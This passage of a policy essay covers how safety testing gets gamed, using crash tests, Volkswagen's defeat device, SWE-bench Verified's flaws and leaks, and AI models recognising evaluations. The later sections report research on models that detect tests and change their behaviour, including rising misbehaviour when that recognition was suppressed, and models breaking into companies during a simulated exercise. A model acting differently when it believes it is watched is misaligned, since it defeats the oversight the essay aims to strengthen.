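The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy closer to the Gujarat experiment: a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors as a neutral intermediary. A developer could no longer hire the evaluator it expected to be most lenient, and an evaluator could report bad news without losing its next contract.

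Central funding would also help give evaluators the "viable business model" that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC they need. Philanthropy can support a few nonprofits, but probably not regular audits of a whole industry. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund with an independent manager and published rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Such a fund could pay evaluators without a new federal body, although payment alone would not settle who chooses them.

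Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* favours a marketplace of assurance providers that rewards rigour. Gujarat's ordinary audit market rewarded leniency, because the plants buying the reports wanted favourable results more than accurate ones. A market for AI audits could work better if the buyers were insurers or large customers that would lose money when a report was wrong.

Under a clearinghouse, developers would have to pay fees and also give unreleased models and security details to an organisation they had not chosen. The clearinghouse would therefore need strict confidentiality rules and some way for a developer to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor. But if developers could reject auditors without giving a reason, they could start shopping for evaluators again.

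The plan's most serious weakness is that developers can opt out. In Gujarat, plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, yet about 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. A developer that expected a bad result from the clearinghouse could stay out and hire its own evaluator. Legislators could make membership compulsory, or large customers could refuse to accept audits arranged outside the clearinghouse.

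If membership were compulsory, the clearinghouse could become the single point of failure. It would control accreditation, money and assignments, so an evaluator it wrongly excluded could lose its income and its access to every developer at once. Officials might also favour evaluators whose findings suited the government. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But political pressure on the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors get the work.

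Separating the functions would limit the damage. One body could accredit evaluators and another could assign them by lottery among those with the right expertise, with a published record of every assignment. That would cost more and take longer to set up. If evaluators outside the scheme could also keep testing models after release and publish their findings, they could catch mistakes the official auditors missed.

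## How does an early test change what gets built?

Even an honest and competent evaluator affects what it measures, because firms build with the result in mind once it influences sales or legal permission. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder call this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they studied American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high admission-test scores, which the ranking counted. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time courses that the ranking left out, or briefly hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rate.

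The economist Charles Goodhart had described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some targets improve what people care about. A manufacturer can get a better result on a safety test by making its product safer in general, by making it safer only in the way the test examines, or by making it behave differently during the test. Carmakers have done all three, in well-documented cases.

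### Crash tests and the passenger's side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a small overlap crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25 per cent of its width, on the driver's side. This imitates a front corner hitting a tree or pole, where the impact misses the car's main front structure. Nearly all cars already did well in an older test with a 40 per cent overlap.

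Manufacturers responded quickly to the small overlap test. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Only about 10 per cent of the first vehicles tested were rated good, and 40 per cent were rated poor.

Drivers appear to have benefited. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die, those in vehicles rated acceptable 11 per cent and those in vehicles rated marginal 5 per cent.

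The crash records did not show which crashes were small overlap, so the figures cover all frontal crashes and probably understate the effect on the type the test simulates. But manufacturers may have improved other safety features in the same redesigns, which would make the test look more effective than it was. IIHS also has an interest in showing that its ratings work.

The front passenger did not always get the same protection as the driver. IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side.

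| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structural performance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more crushing of the passenger space |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more crushing |
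| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more crushing, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more crushing |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more crushing, and the door opened |

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the conference paper on these tests, attributes the differences in rating mainly to the passenger side's weaker structure. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, since the steering wheel and pedals need supports that also brace the driver's side. But IIHS also ran the older, 40 per cent overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran the older test on that side, whereas only IIHS had run the small overlap test, and only on the driver's side. The RAV4 was therefore strong on both sides in the older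 test but weak on the passenger side in the small overlap test.

Every car has a driver, so IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and those that did so were not cheating. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017 and had tested 16 small SUVs by the following April. AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reports that five of the seven in the latest round earned a good rating. These were different models from the first seven, so the comparison isn't exact, but by 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

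### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road, unlike a car with a weak passenger side, which is equally weak in both. The US Environmental Protection Agency certified cars using laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised they could not meet the limits and still attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat.

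Volkswagen's software recognised the published test sequence. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's list of the cues it used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure. The car used its emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

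Manufacturers had to retest cars already in use, and EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress. Any further test that followed the published sequence would have given Volkswagen's software the cues it needed to recognise a test. EPA had known about defeat devices for decades, and in 1973 had accused Volkswagen of using one.

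The researchers who made the discovery were not looking for fraud at one company. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, hired West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the contract at about $69,000. The team put portable analysers in the cars and drove them over five routes in California.

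Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in California's official laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural route. High emissions on a particular road therefore did not prove that a manufacturer had cheated.

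Volkswagen took advantage of this ambiguity. For more than 18 months its employees told regulators that innocent technical faults explained the results. In 2014 they improved the software's ability to recognise a test and installed the change in existing cars, describing it as an update for durability and emissions. In September 2015 EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

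An inspector could have found some of the one-sided SUVs by removing the bumper covers, but a Volkswagen in test mode looked clean however carefully the laboratory measured it. To catch it, someone had to test the car in a way its software did not recognise as a test.

### SWE-bench Verified

AI developers have run into a version of the crash-test problem with SWE-bench Verified, a measure of how well models write software. Each task comes from a real bug or feature request in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the project's code, and must write a change that resolves it. Automated tests then check whether the change works without breaking anything else.

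Researchers published SWE-bench in 2023, but some of its tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published a selected set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), developers came to report scores on this set routinely when they released models. OpenAI also tracked coding progress under its Preparedness Framework. A common set of checked problems with automatic scoring made it easy to compare a new model with its competitors.

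In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame. It audited 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138:

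- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.
- In 5.1 per cent, there were other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best models were close to that, so their remaining failures were weak evidence of their ability.

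Some models' training data also included the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each of the three reproduced the solution or details of the text for at least some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, it used details of the project's release notes from its training data to correctly infer a requirement that the problem didn't state.

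OpenAI competes on these scores, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July.

SWE-bench Verified tests a capability that customers want, so the same kinds of error would have different consequences in a safety test. A safety test can give misleading results without anyone cheating. If the answers to a hacking test leak into a model's training data, the model will look more dangerous than it is. If the test accepts only one way of breaking into a system, a model that finds another way will fail and look safer than it is. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests carries a different risk, because a developer can train the model to refuse the published requests while it still answers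 similar ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it, since test questions often look different from what real users write. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of real use, including conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered questions about whether it came from a test.

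The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given a random test record and a random real one, it rates the test record as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Newer commercial models did better than older ones from the same company, although Anthropic's oldest model was also a small one.

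Writing style accounted for part of what the models noticed. Li and colleagues found that models consistently judged records of real use involving Claude models to be more realistic than records involving OpenAI or Google models, and corrected for this. They also chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability. Their results therefore indicate what a model can recognise when asked, but they did not measure whether it considers the matter unprompted or changes its behaviour.

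The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that misbehaviour increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator, removed this recognition in 2025. Li and colleagues cite similar interventions by several groups, including Anthropic in 2026, that shifted safety-relevant behaviour. Such experiments are more informative than a correlation because the researchers change the recognition and keep the task the same. But the intervention might also suppress something else, such as general caution. Altering the model's activity by the same amount in a random direction would help rule this out.

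Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested make little difference to what they do. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that three things can diverge substantially in openly available models: detecting a test, changing behaviour in response, and being open to outside control of that response. An evaluator who counts only how often a model mentions being tested could therefore overestimate or underestimate the problem.

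*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried about models' motives, and told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal.

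Volkswagen's engineers knew the cars were dirty and had a commercial reason to hide it. With a model there may be no such plan, so the comparison fails on this point. Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse as well as better, because it may take actions in an apparent simulation that it would otherwise avoid. The models that broke into real companies during Irregular's exercises had been told that nothing around them was real.

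### Keeping a test useful

Testers can keep a test demanding by tightening it on a schedule. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, began publishing ratings in 1997 and announces changes to its requirements in advance, so manufacturers have time to design for them. In 2020, for example, it replaced a frontal crash into a stationary barrier with one in which the car and the barrier both move. The drawback is that the same number of stars means different things in different years. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, largely because the later rating gave much more weight to equipment that helps prevent crashes. A buyer comparing a five-star car from 2005 with a four-star car from 2017 could easily choose the less safe one.

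Testing some old products under the new rules helps people compare results from different years. This is fairly easy with cars, but AI developers often withdraw old models. A measure with no maximum score, such as METR's time horizon, postpones the problem, though it still needs harder tasks as models improve.

Keeping test questions secret guards against the kind of leaks that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI now favours privately written tests. As long as the questions stay secret, an evaluator can reuse them and compare results over several years. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for flaws, and an evaluator who runs them on a developer's computers has to trust the developer not to keep a copy.

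Evaluators can replace some questions each year to limit the damage from a leak. Suppose an evaluator keeps 150 of a test's 200 questions and writes 50 new ones. A new model gets 80 per cent of the old questions right but only 60 per cent of the new ones. The new questions may be harder, or the old ones may have leaked. If last year's model scored 60 per cent on the old questions and also gets 60 per cent on the new ones, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and a leak is the more likely explanation. With only 50 new questions, a gap of a few points could be chance.

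Keeping the test sequence secret would have defeated Volkswagen's software, which relied on a published one. Secrecy works less well against an AI model that recognises the general style of a test, so evaluators also need evidence from real use. Europe added a road test for emissions in 2017, according to the ICCT. Road results are harder to compare from year to year because traffic, weather and hills vary. On a long drive between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit, yet met it on flat stretches at a steady speed. An evaluator can reduce this variation by fixing the route and averaging many drives, but a more predictable drive is easier for software to recognise.

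For AI, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes comparing tests with records of the institute's own staff using Anthropic's coding tool. This helps show whether a model notices the artificial surroundings of a test or the unusual task. The institute acknowledges that some recognition may be unavoidable, because models probably do not yet perform the most dangerous tasks in real use. A road test works because every diesel car emits exhaust on every journey, but a model might handle millions of ordinary requests before it meets the situation an evaluator is worried about, so a clean record in real use is much weaker evidence.

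An expiry date deals with results that nobody has withdrawn but that no longer describe the product or the state of the art. Euro NCAP treats a rating as expired after six years. That would be far too long for an AI benchmark, since OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. An expiry date breaks the series of results unless the evaluator runs the old and new tests side by side for a while, which roughly doubles the work. Expiry also goes against the interests of everyone who has learned to read the old score, and those interests are part of what causes lock-in.

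Instead of a date, the publisher could name a score at which the test will lapse, but it would have to choose the score carefully. If OpenAI had promised in 2024 to retire SWE-bench Verified once a model reached 90 per cent, the flawed problems would have kept any model that had not seen the answers below that score. The benchmark would have stayed in use until a model had memorised enough of the answers to reach 90 per cent.
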